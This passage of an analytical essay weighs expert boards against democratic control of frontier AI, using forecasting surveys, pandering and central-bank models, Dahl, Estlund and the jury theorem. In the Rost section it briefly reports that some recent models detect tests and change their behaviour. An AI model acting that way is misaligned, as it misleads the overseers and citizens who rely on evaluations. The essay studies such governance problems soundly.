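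Some of the forecasts went out of date almost at once. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, and the public's median was 2037. In November, METR reported that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months, so they probably passed the experts' 2030 milestone in 2026. This calculation is rough because METR's doubling time is for tasks that models complete with 50% success, not 80%.

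On this question, the experts did better than the public but worse than the superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), whose median forecast was 2028. Forecasting AI is evidently a different skill from knowing a lot about it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that two prominent forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. They were right to revise their forecasts as evidence came in, but a regulator that had planned around their 2025 dates would have had to start again.

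Experts disagree most about catastrophe, although the best-known estimates are a few years older. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger discuss it for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

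Suppose two experts on a licensing board are judging a model that would bring benefits of 10 but could cause a catastrophe with harm of 1,000. The sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, so expects harm of 1.2 and approves the model. The worried member puts it at 20%, so expects harm of 200 and refuses. When experts disagree this widely, whoever appoints the board's majority in effect makes the decision.

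The claim that experts know better than voters is strong for questions that a test can answer and weak for forecasts of catastrophe. Disagreement among experts makes a board's verdict less useful than its members' separate estimates, which elected officials could compare, but it does not show that voters know better. Even unanimous experts could not settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is partly a value judgement.

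### How much harm pandering does

Elections can change what officials do. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) found that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. That looks like pandering, though we can't tell from this which sentences were right. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) cites research showing that households pay less for electricity in US states that elect their utility regulators. The elected regulators might be pandering at the expense of investment in the grid, or the appointed ones might be too generous to the utilities.

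Maskin and Tirole built a mathematical model to work out when pandering is bad enough to justify insulating officials from elections. An official makes one decision in each of two terms, with an election in between. Each decision has a right option and a wrong one, and the option voters favour is right with probability *m*. The official always knows which option is right. With probability *s* she shares the public's interest and prefers the right option, and otherwise she prefers the wrong one. The public gets one point for each right decision.

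Let *s* be 0.7 and *m* be 0.6. If voters decide directly, they choose the popular option both times, so the public scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If an insulated official decides, she follows her own preference both times, so the public scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

An elected official panders if keeping her job matters more to her than getting her way on the first decision. She chooses the popular option, which scores 0.6, and voters re-elect her without having learned anything about her. She then faces no further election, so she follows her own preference, which scores 0.7 and brings the total to 1.3.

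An official who cares more about the decision than about her job follows her preference from the start. Voters don't yet know whether she was right, but they can use her choice to judge whether she shares their interest. The chance that she does is 78% if she chose the popular option and 61% if she chose the unpopular one. The chance for a newcomer is 70%, so voters re-elect the official after a popular choice and replace her after an unpopular one.

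| Official's interest | Right option | Probability | What happens | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public's | Popular | 0.42 | Right, re-elected, right again | 2 |
| Same as the public's | Unpopular | 0.28 | Right, but voters replace her | 1.7 |
| Different | Popular | 0.18 | Wrong, and voters replace her | 0.7 |
| Different | Unpopular | 0.12 | Wrong, re-elected, wrong again | 0 |

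Multiplying the points by the probabilities gives 0.84 + 0.476 + 0.126 + 0 = 1.442. Voters sometimes remove a good official for being right, but they remove enough bad ones to make elections slightly better than insulating officials from voters.

The ranking changes if the public is better informed. The table below repeats the calculation with the popular option right 80% of the time and adds a case in which voters quickly learn how the first decision turned out.

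| Who decides | Formula | *m* = 0.6 | *m* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 2*m* | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Insulated official | 2*s* | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Elected official who panders | *m* + *s* | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Elected official who doesn't pander | *s*[1 + *s* + 2*m*(1 − *s*)] | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| Elected official, voters learn quickly | 1 + *s* | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An elected official who panders is never the best choice, because her score is the average of the two scores above it. An insulated official does better than a direct vote only when *s* is higher than *m*. If capture lowered *s* to 0.55, the insulated official would score 1.1, and the public would do better to vote on everything, even at *m* = 0.6.

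An example shows why quick learning matters so much. Suppose keeping her job is worth 2.5 to the official and getting her way is worth 1. Voters have an 80% chance of finding out before the election whether she was right. If they find out, they judge her on the result. Otherwise, they re-elect her only if she made the popular choice. The hardest official to discipline is one who wants the popular option when it is wrong. Choosing it is worth 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 to her, but the right option is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, so she chooses the right one, as does every other kind of official. The first decision is always right, which scores 1, and the second scores 0.7 as usual.

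Voters learn the results of some decisions about frontier AI sooner than others. If hospitals close weeks after a model's release, everyone will know. The effects on jobs may take years to become clear, and if officials refuse to allow a model's release, nobody will see what it would have done. An official can therefore pander to frightened voters by refusing too many releases for a long time before anyone can show she was wrong.

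Maskin and Tirole would give technical decisions to unelected officials, because a politician who might lose her job by acting on what she learns has less reason to gather the information. But they would give the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to elected officials. When the stakes are high, officials care more about their legacy and are less likely to pander, so voters can learn something about them. These two lessons conflict for frontier AI, because the decision to release a potentially catastrophic model is both technical and important.

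One way to reconcile the two lessons is to let politicians decide and have experts evaluate the results. Maskin and Tirole point out that an independent evaluation body can help voters judge an elected official's performance without sharing the official's power. If experts published how past AI decisions turned out, politicians' decisions would move closer to the bottom row of the table.

The model is a weaker argument for experts than it looks, because it assumes that elected and insulated officials are equally knowledgeable and equally likely to share the public's interest. Insulation therefore helps only by preventing pandering. The case for experts is stronger than in the model if regulators know more than ministers, and weaker if companies can influence regulators more easily.

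### Keeping a promise that has become expensive

Voters often give politicians little credit for preventing harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. AI safety rules may have the same problem, since the public can see when a rule delays a product but not when it prevents an attack.

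A government may also have good reason to break a promise later. Suppose it announces that it will refuse any model that fails a safety test. A company spends billions training a model that then fails. The money is already spent, customers are waiting and a foreign rival has a similar product, so the government is tempted to approve the model anyway. A company that expects this will spend less on safety from the start.

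Economists call this time inconsistency, and its best-known application is to inflation. Surprise inflation can briefly raise output and employment, so a government that has promised stable prices is tempted to break that promise. *Central bank independence*, a 2026 speech by the president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, traces the idea to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, and its application to monetary policy to Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983.

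In a simple version of their argument, a government gains 4 points for each percentage point by which inflation, *x*, exceeds what people expected, *e*, and loses *x*²/2 from inflation itself:

4(*x* − *e*) − *x*²/2.

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 4% inflation, which gives it 16 − 8 = 8 points. But people see this coming and expect 4%. The inflation then surprises nobody, so the government scores −8. It would have scored 0 if it could have committed to stable prices.

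Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 solution was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker gives inflation twice as much weight as society does, she chooses 2% inflation instead of 4%, and society loses 2 points instead of 8. Rogoff did not want to take this too far, because a banker who cares only about inflation responds badly to economic shocks. An AI regulator similarly averse to risk would keep the government's promise about failed models, but it might also stick to an old test after evidence had shown it to be useless.

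### What central banks have shown

Central banks are the standard precedent for leaving decisions to experts. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Independence seemed to make little difference to growth or unemployment.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), they used earlier indexes to score each bank's independence and plotted the scores against economic results, without controlling for anything else. Jeffrey Fuhrer later used the same countries and definitions. He found that independence alone explained only about 8% of the variation in inflation, and that the relationship was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for other economic conditions.

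Adam Posen questioned whether central bank independence causes low inflation. He argued that a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation can bring about both. If so, a country without such opposition could copy the German central bank's charter and still have high inflation. Similarly, an AI regulator might depend on strong public or industry support for safety to withstand pressure, whatever its statute.

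According to the Congressional Research Service's reading of the evidence, the rules that seemed to lower inflation in rich countries were mostly limits on central-bank lending to governments, while rules that insulated the governing board from politics had a negligible effect. This is a difficulty for AI because advocates of an independent regulator usually want to copy the insulated board, and AI has no exact counterpart to a ban on lending to the treasury. The nearest equivalent may be a firm legal limit on what a government can ask the regulator to approve.

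Research since then has been more favorable to central bank independence. The Bundesbank's review concludes that the effect is often smaller in studies that account for reverse causation, but still important. The Bundesbank has an obvious interest in the subject, although its review includes the critics. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) studied 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that reforms increasing independence made monetary policy more disciplined and more credible, especially in democracies. Because they followed changes in the law, their results are harder to explain by lasting differences between countries. However, a country might reform its central bank just as it becomes less tolerant of inflation, and that change in attitude could also explain the results.

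Evidence on political pressure also supports independence. According to Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, presidential pressure on the Federal Reserve has raised inflation without affecting economic growth. Legal protection does not stop politicians from applying pressure. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, in which about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence.

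The United States could not easily give an AI regulator the same legal protection. In June 2026, the Supreme Court blocked President Trump's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor but widened his power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission and other bodies, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026).

### Does AI have an inflation target?

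A government can set a central bank's goal and still let the bank choose its methods. Econofact, a site where economists explain policy, points out that the British government sets the Bank of England's 2% inflation target, while the Federal Reserve chose 2% itself as its interpretation of the "stable prices" that Congress asked for. In both cases, anyone can compare the target with the published inflation rate. Otmar Issing, the European Central Bank's first chief economist, argues that a democracy can justify an independent central bank only if the bank has a clear and narrow mandate.

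The obvious equivalent for AI would be a maximum acceptable risk, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, but nobody could tell whether the regulator was meeting it. A regulator that met this target exactly would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and one that allowed ten times as much risk would still have a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the regulator was meeting the target.

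Test results are easier to observe than harm. Parliament could, for example, order the regulator to refuse any model that helps an untrained person complete certain steps towards making a biological weapon. But a test measures only what a model can do, and the harm also depends on who gets access to it and how well others defend themselves. Companies could also train models to do well on the test without making them safer. Incident counts measure harm more directly, but they arrive too late to prevent the worst cases.

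AI has possible targets for particular dangers, but none as broad and easy to check as the inflation rate. The central bank precedent therefore supports an expert body that applies a published test for one danger much more strongly than a board with a general instruction to keep AI safe. Maskin and Tirole reach a similar view for a different reason. They would give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones, because voters can use an elected official's choices to decide whether to keep her.

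### Speed and secrecy

AI can change faster than laws do. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its AI Office gained its powers over frontier models only in August 2026. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered that the latest models be in use within 30 days of public release. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, takes this deadline as a sign that democratic governments fear authoritarian rivals can adopt AI faster. Enow proposes standing expert bodies that make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives, subject to audit and review.

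Some decisions are also hard to make in public. If a regulator announces that a model can exploit a certain flaw in hospital software, attackers may learn where to look before anyone has fixed it. A small group with security clearance can discuss the evidence without that danger.

But these arguments support delegation without showing that the delegates should be independent. A minister can decide in an afternoon, and the Commerce Department applied its export controls to Anthropic's models in June without an independent board. Parliaments can also debate the rules slowly and leave only their application to a faster body, which is roughly what Enow recommends.

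Speed can also make mistakes worse. Enow cites China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives confined people who had no effective way to challenge the results. Secrecy causes a related problem in Maskin and Tirole's model, because voters cannot discipline an official if they never learn how the decision turned out. Publishing the evidence once the danger has passed, or showing it to a legislative committee with security clearance, would restore some of that discipline.

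### Which decisions suit which officials

The four premises apply to some decisions much better than to others. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) offers a way to sort these decisions. In the model, a politician wants to do just well enough to win re-election, while a bureaucrat wants to look as talented as possible to future employers and professional peers. Outsiders see only the results, which depend on talent, effort and luck.

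Let *T* be the variance of talent, or how much officials differ in ability, and let *L* be the variance of luck. If the cost of effort is half its square, the bureaucrat's effort is *T*/(*T* + *L*) and the politician's is 1/√(2π(*T* + *L*)), where π is the usual 3.14. With *L* = 1, the two respond to differences in talent in opposite ways:

| Differences in talent | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
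|---|---|---|
| Small (*T* = 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Large (*T* = 4) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

When talent varies a lot, good results are a convincing sign of talent, so bureaucrats work hard to achieve them. A politician's re-election then depends more on her ability, and extra effort is less likely to change whether she wins. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or in which nobody knows who has the necessary ability.

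In a companion paper, they add that bureaucrats are better where time inconsistency is a problem or powerful interests have a lot at stake. Politicians are better where the public's wishes may change, one policy affects many others, or the government should compensate the losers. These criteria give mixed results for the five decisions about frontier AI.

| Decision | Reasons to prefer experts | Reasons to prefer politicians |
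|---|---|---|
| Training | A few companies have a lot at stake | Limits affect defence, jobs and research together |
| Testing | It takes rare technical ability | Few, once the goals are clear |
| Release | Governments will be tempted to approve failed models | The public's view of acceptable risk may change |
| Liability | Developers and insurers will lobby hard | The rules affect many other industries |
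| Data centres | Engineers understand the electricity grid | Neighbours may deserve compensation |

Decisions about testing are the clearest case for experts, and decisions about data centres are probably the clearest case for politicians. Liability is harder to assign because it mainly determines who bears a loss. Alesina and Tabellini find that voters who don't know whether they will win or lose would generally leave such questions to a bureaucrat, provided someone can instruct the bureaucrat to be fair. For AI, people would first have to agree on what counts as fair.

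Politicians also choose which decisions to delegate, and their interests may differ from the public's. Alesina and Tabellini expect them to keep control of decisions that distribute money, because they can use those decisions to win supporters. Politicians are therefore likely to keep control of data-centre permits and the accompanying tax breaks, whoever tests the models.

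## The case for democratic control

Under democratic control, citizens or the people they elect make the decisions about frontier AI, or can reverse them. The oldest alternative is guardianship, Plato's idea that a wise and public-spirited few should rule. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, spent much of his career arguing against it. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) chose the example most favourable to guardians, because few subjects are as complicated as nuclear weapons and no other government decision could kill so many people.

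Supporters of democratic control rely on four separate arguments:

- people who bear a risk should have a say in it;
- rules backed by force need an authority that expertise alone does not give;
- many judges can outperform a few;
- rules that people accept last longer and are better obeyed.

The arguments about risk and authority could hold even if voters made somewhat worse decisions than experts. But the arguments about judgement and obedience are claims about results, so evidence can count against them.

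### A say for the people at risk

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) starts from the principle that a government should give equal consideration to the interests of everyone its decisions bind. He admits that this principle alone does not require democracy, because unelected guardians could promise to weigh everyone's interests equally. He distrusts this promise because he agrees with John Stuart Mill that people are safe from harm by others only as far as they can protect themselves. A developer's shareholders might gain from releasing a model early, while patients would suffer if someone used it to shut down a hospital. Without a say in the release, the patients would depend on the shareholders' goodwill.

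Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that people should have a say in AI even when their input doesn't improve the outcome. In their view, developers who shape people's lives without listening to them fail to treat them as equals and instead dominate them.

Taken literally, the principle covers far too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the men should get a vote on it. Under a narrower, more plausible version, people should have a say when someone else imposes on them a risk of serious harm that they cannot avoid. This covers the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe, but not a firm's loss of customers to a better product. Losing a job to AI is harder to classify, since employers have long been free to buy labour-saving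 machines.

Even the narrow version poses a problem for national democracy. A model released in California could also harm people in Nigeria, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the people they could kill live everywhere. Future people, who would lose the most from human extinction, cannot vote.

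But a national board of experts would not represent foreigners or future people either, unless its mandate required it to consider their interests, and a parliament could adopt the same rule. Their exclusion from national elections is therefore a poor argument for giving control to experts, though it does mean that a national majority cannot claim to speak for everyone at risk.

### Dahl's reply to the guardians

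Guardians would need to know which goals are worth pursuing and how to achieve them, and have the virtue to put the public's interest before their own. Dahl doubted that any group had all of this, and thought specialists had no special competence in moral questions. In a 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, the American Catholic bishops were certain that starting a nuclear war was always wrong, but much less definite about how much risk of nuclear war a country could accept to deter an enemy. Dahl saw nothing in the training of physicists or generals that would help them answer that question.

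Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies. One would probably prevent nuclear war, but if war came anyway, nearly every American would die. The other would be less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war is 2% under the first strategy and 8% under the second, the expected loss is about 2% of the population in both cases. An expert can do this calculation, but it doesn't settle whether the death of everyone is only four times as bad as the death of a quarter. Dahl concluded that there could be no "expert" answer.

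He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most chose the certain option, but when the researchers described the same options differently, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones, so people with technical training can evidently be just as inconsistent about risk as anyone else.

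Dahl thought that specialists made poor practical judgements too. For example, when the United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder. In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), Dahl extended his argument to government in general, arguing that every policy needs both moral and technical judgement.

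Shaveko (2024) objects in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes skills and virtues that some people have more of than others. This seems true, since someone who has thought about the ethics of risk for years will probably notice mistakes that most of us would miss. But Dahl's reply still holds if knowing how a model works does not give a person that skill. Somebody would also have to decide who the moral experts were.

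Dahl's argument applies only to true guardians, who hold power permanently unless the public takes it back by revolution. He did not object to delegating lesser decisions to experts, whom he wanted "on tap, not on top". A licensing board that parliament can overrule is therefore compatible with his view. But some decisions about frontier AI, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, cannot be undone. For those, the power to overrule the experts is useful only if parliament can use it beforehand.

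### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the move from expertise to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Such a person would need both authority and legitimacy, which Estlund distinguishes. Authority is the moral power to put others under an obligation by commanding them. Legitimacy means that the state may permissibly issue and enforce the command because of the process that produced it.

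Consent gives a doctor the right to operate on a patient, but most people have never consented to their government. Estlund therefore looks for a justification for its authority that every reasonable point of view could accept. He does not count objections from people who are vicious or want to rule over other races, for example. Estlund thinks that even if the pope knows God's will, the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. The same objection applies to an AI expert who wants to govern by expertise alone, even if the expert is right.

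Estlund concludes that a procedure must be fair and also better than chance at finding good answers, since tossing a coin is fair but nobody would obey a law chosen that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. The verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials are reasonably good at telling the guilty from the innocent.

Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education improves political judgement, but he thinks people can reasonably suspect that the educated share a hidden bias that outweighs this benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey gives a possible example, since its "elite" respondents cared less about AI safety than the other respondents. This could reflect better judgement or an expectation of benefiting from AI, and the survey data don't establish which.

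Estlund's test is hard to apply because he has no general theory of which suspicions are reasonable. If a vague worry about bias is enough to disqualify experts, a similar worry might disqualify almost any arrangement. He doesn't insist on equal power, and is unsure he would object to the greater power of legislators, judges and appointed officials. An AI regulator created by statute could meet his standard. His argument would be strongest against officials who claimed a right to block models simply because they understood how the models work. It applies less to companies, which impose risks on the public but do not command obedience.

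In another paper, Estlund warns that a right not to be ruled by others may depend on competence. We accept limits on a person's right to make bad choices when they lack the ability to choose. Anyone who argues from people's equal standing, as Wielinga and Buijsman do, therefore has to consider how well voters decide.

### How legitimate are the bodies that exist?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six existing arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on legitimacy and five other standards. The arrangements range from American courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. His test of legitimacy is whether an arrangement's decisions are justified publicly, in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept.

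Sentencing software was rated "strained". COMPAS, a widely used program, predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers, and its maker keeps the method secret, so defendants cannot examine it. The Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI was rated "adequate" for legitimacy and "strong" for accountability. Manufacturers must provide evidence that any qualified person could review, the agency's advisory committees meet in public, and it can withdraw a device from sale. Nobody elects the agency's reviewers, so by this standard a body of experts can be fairly legitimate if it gives its reasons.

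Across the six cases, legitimacy and people's power to contest decisions were more consistently strained than the ability to correct a system or shut it down. Rost also thinks publishing information will help less as models improve, because some recent models detect tests and change their behaviour. Even an honest report of such a test could mislead both citizens and the experts who wrote it. These ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether powerful AI is harder to govern legitimately or whether its institutions are just newer.

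### When many judges beat a few

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved what we now call the jury theorem. Suppose the members of a group vote independently between two options, one of which is right, and each member has the same chance *p* of choosing correctly. If *p* is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below 50%, that chance approaches zero.

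Three voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is over 99%. But if 101 voters are each right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. A small difference in how often individual voters are right can therefore make a large electorate much more or much less reliable than its members.

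Better-informed judges can make up for smaller numbers. Nine independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will reach a correct majority about 90% of the time, more often than the 101 voters would. Matching them would take around 165 voters. On these assumptions, any national electorate would easily outperform the experts.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that people judge independently. Suppose that half the time, everyone in a group follows a single source, such as a television programme, which is no more reliable than one member, and the rest of the time they judge independently.

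| Group | Each member right | Majority right if independent | Majority right if they share a source half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 101 voters | 55% | 84% | 70% |
| 1 million voters | 55% | Almost 100% | 78% |
| 101 voters | 45% | 16% | 30% |

If voters all rely on the same source, a million of them do slightly worse than nine experts. Adding another million would not help, because they would all make the same mistake whenever the source is wrong.

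Voters can share errors without copying each other. In Estlund's example, Joe and Jane make up their own minds and are each right 60% of the time, but they happen to think so similarly that they always vote the same way. Their two votes contain no more information than one. But following an opinion leader can make voters more accurate if they judge well when to trust the leader. If voters all asked the same chatbot about AI policy, the chatbot would be a newer source of shared error. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that calls for democratic control underestimate how much AI already influences democratic processes.

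Forecasts of AI progress are an example of shared error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most of the public and most of the experts expected models to master eight-hour software tasks years later than they probably did, so polling more people would not have corrected the forecast.

Estlund himself thinks the jury theorem is too shaky a foundation for democracy. Political choices usually have more than two options, and the two that reach a final vote may both be bad. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to several options, but it still holds only if voters are more likely to choose the best option than any other. Nobody has shown that voters meet this condition on frontier AI. The theorem gives a good reason to consult many independent people, including outside experts, but a much weaker reason to trust a majority.

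### What voters don't know

Jason Brennan makes the best-known case against trusting voters in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never decides a national election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, and many know very little about them. Brennan compares an uninformed electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. He argues that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury. The possible remedies he discusses include extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws.

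Estlund answers that people can decide well without doing well on quizzes. Parents, for example, give poor answers to survey questions about children's health and education but may still raise their children sensibly. This is a fair reply for many political questions. A voter who has lost a job can judge how the government has treated unemployed people without understanding machine learning. But the reply does not help with questions that only a technical test can answer.

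Brennan's principle also applies to experts. A licensing board that relied on a developer's misleading test results would be just as incompetent as an electorate that ignored good ones. So voter ignorance is a strong reason not to have voters make technical findings, but it doesn't show that whoever makes those findings should also decide what to do about them.

### Acceptance and obedience

Wielinga and Buijsman cite research going back to 1975 which found that people are more satisfied with a result when they think the procedure was fair, even if the result goes against them. In a 2019 experiment they describe, groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining the algorithm did not make it seem fairer to participants, but letting them discuss and change its results did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Participants may have valued being heard, or they may have found that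 the algorithm's division was hard to improve.

People who are satisfied with how a rule was made may still not obey it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler found that Chicago residents who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, but people who obey the law may also be more inclined to respect the courts. Better evidence comes from *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman. Players in their experiment could each gain by cheating a partner, and voted on whether to penalise cheats. A computer sometimes overrode the vote, which let the researchers compare penalties chosen by the players with identical ones imposed by the computer. Players cooperated more when they had chosen the penalties themselves.

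The effect seems real, but it may matter little for rules on training and release, which bind only a handful of companies. Inspectors and fines can make those companies obey whether or not the public likes the rules. Public acceptance matters more when many people have to cooperate, for example if a government asked businesses to stop using a model whose weights were already public.

The claim that democratic rules last longer is doubtful, and of the four arguments it gives democratic control the least support. All but two of the 48 American states ratified the ban on alcohol that took effect in 1920, but millions of people ignored it, and the country repealed it in 1933. The Federal Reserve, whose leaders are not elected, has existed since 1913. Wlezien's thermostat model also predicts that public demand for AI rules will fall after a strong law passes, so the law may lose the majority that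 supported it.

### More participation or better government?

Opponents of participation do not necessarily oppose democracy. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He has five objections:

- nothing about AI creates a need for legitimacy that extra participation would meet;
- participation duplicates existing government;
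- it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice;
- it has moral blind spots of its own;
- it is the wrong response to the injustices that led people to ask for it.

He would rather make the agencies that carry out policy more democratic. This is good advice where such agencies have clear powers, as in the EU. In the United States, the objection about duplication is weaker for frontier models, because Congress has not yet passed a law for an agency to carry out. The objection about resources applies almost everywhere, since a lobbyist can attend a weekday hearing far more easily than a nurse can. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) regard eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

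A majority can also be right about a problem but demand the wrong remedy. For example, people who fear dangerous models might vote only for a halt to new data centres.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think many people on both sides of the AI debate have chosen the wrong remedy. They sort positions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, that delay its effects. Many AI executives see the power but overlook the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore focus on slowing the technology. Others understand the bottlenecks well but use them to protect existing professions and institutions from change. The three researchers cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

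Their own position, the "missing quadrant", takes both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to know how to make trials faster without making them less useful. They call for institutional reform and more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, which they consider the most neglected defence.

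If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most of the important decisions about AI will be made over years in hospitals, schools, courts and workplaces. The people affected know a lot about these places and can see when a policy is failing, so democratic control should work fairly well there. It would work much worse if a single release could cause a catastrophe before anyone could react, because voters could not learn from the mistake. People may disagree about voters' role because they have different views of how quickly AI can do irreversible harm.

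### Can politics set the goals and experts choose the means?

The usual compromise is to let elected politicians decide what a policy should achieve and leave experts to work out how. The philosopher Thomas Christiano's *The Rule of the Many* (1996) defends a version in which citizens choose society's aims. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) gives two reasons that seem to support this division: voting cannot establish a scientific fact, and many decisions about AI concern effects on work or privacy that anyone can understand.

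The political scientist Bruce Gilley would divide the work differently, giving highly technical problems to experts and technically uncertain ones to democracy. Ryan, in *“Technocracy,” democracy ... and corruption and trust*, argues against this division. Frontier AI is hard to place under it because the risk of a catastrophe is both highly technical and very uncertain. Dahl had a similar doubt about separating goals from means. Even people who agree on a goal disagree about which means are acceptable and what they will lead to, and he did not believe any group had the expertise to settle such questions.

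Suppose a country bans the release of any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above a certain probability. Who should set that limit is a good test of the case for democratic control. Companies now largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the EU's code of practice asks makers of the most advanced models to define their own criteria.

The limit looks like a goal, so under the usual compromise, parliament should choose it. If a model's benefit is *B* and the harm of a catastrophe is *H*, releasing the model is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is below *B*/*H*. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, the limit is 1%. If voters think the harm is 10,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. Since *B* varies between models, parliament must also decide whether a model that helps cure diseases may carry more risk than one that writes advertisements.

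Suppose parliament sets the limit at 1% risk and five experts estimate the risk of a new model at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 3% and 10%. A regulator that uses the median, 0.5%, approves the model, while one that uses the average, about 2.8%, refuses it. In this example, the choice between median and average decides whether the public faces the risk, though it looks like a technical detail and the usual compromise would leave it to the experts. The same is true of the choice of experts.

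A limit on the risk from each model also does not cap the total risk. If companies released 50 models in a year and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%. Members of parliament who thought a 1% limit was cautious would probably find that total unacceptable.

So politicians need to understand the means to set this goal properly, and the experts' choice of means affects the goal. The compromise can still work if the two groups take turns. Experts would first show parliament which past models each possible rule would have blocked. Parliament would then set the limit for one model, the total for a year and the method of combining estimates, and the experts would design the tests and make the estimates. A minister who later wanted to release a model that failed would have to publicly ask parliament to change the rule.

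## How political pressure shaped the rules for genetic engineering, medicines and nuclear power

Governments have had to divide decisions between experts and the public before. In disputes over gene splicing, medicines, nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops, outsiders pressed for change and got at least part of what they wanted. All four disputes began more than 25 years ago, so we can check some of each side's predictions.

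### Scientists write their own rules at Asilomar

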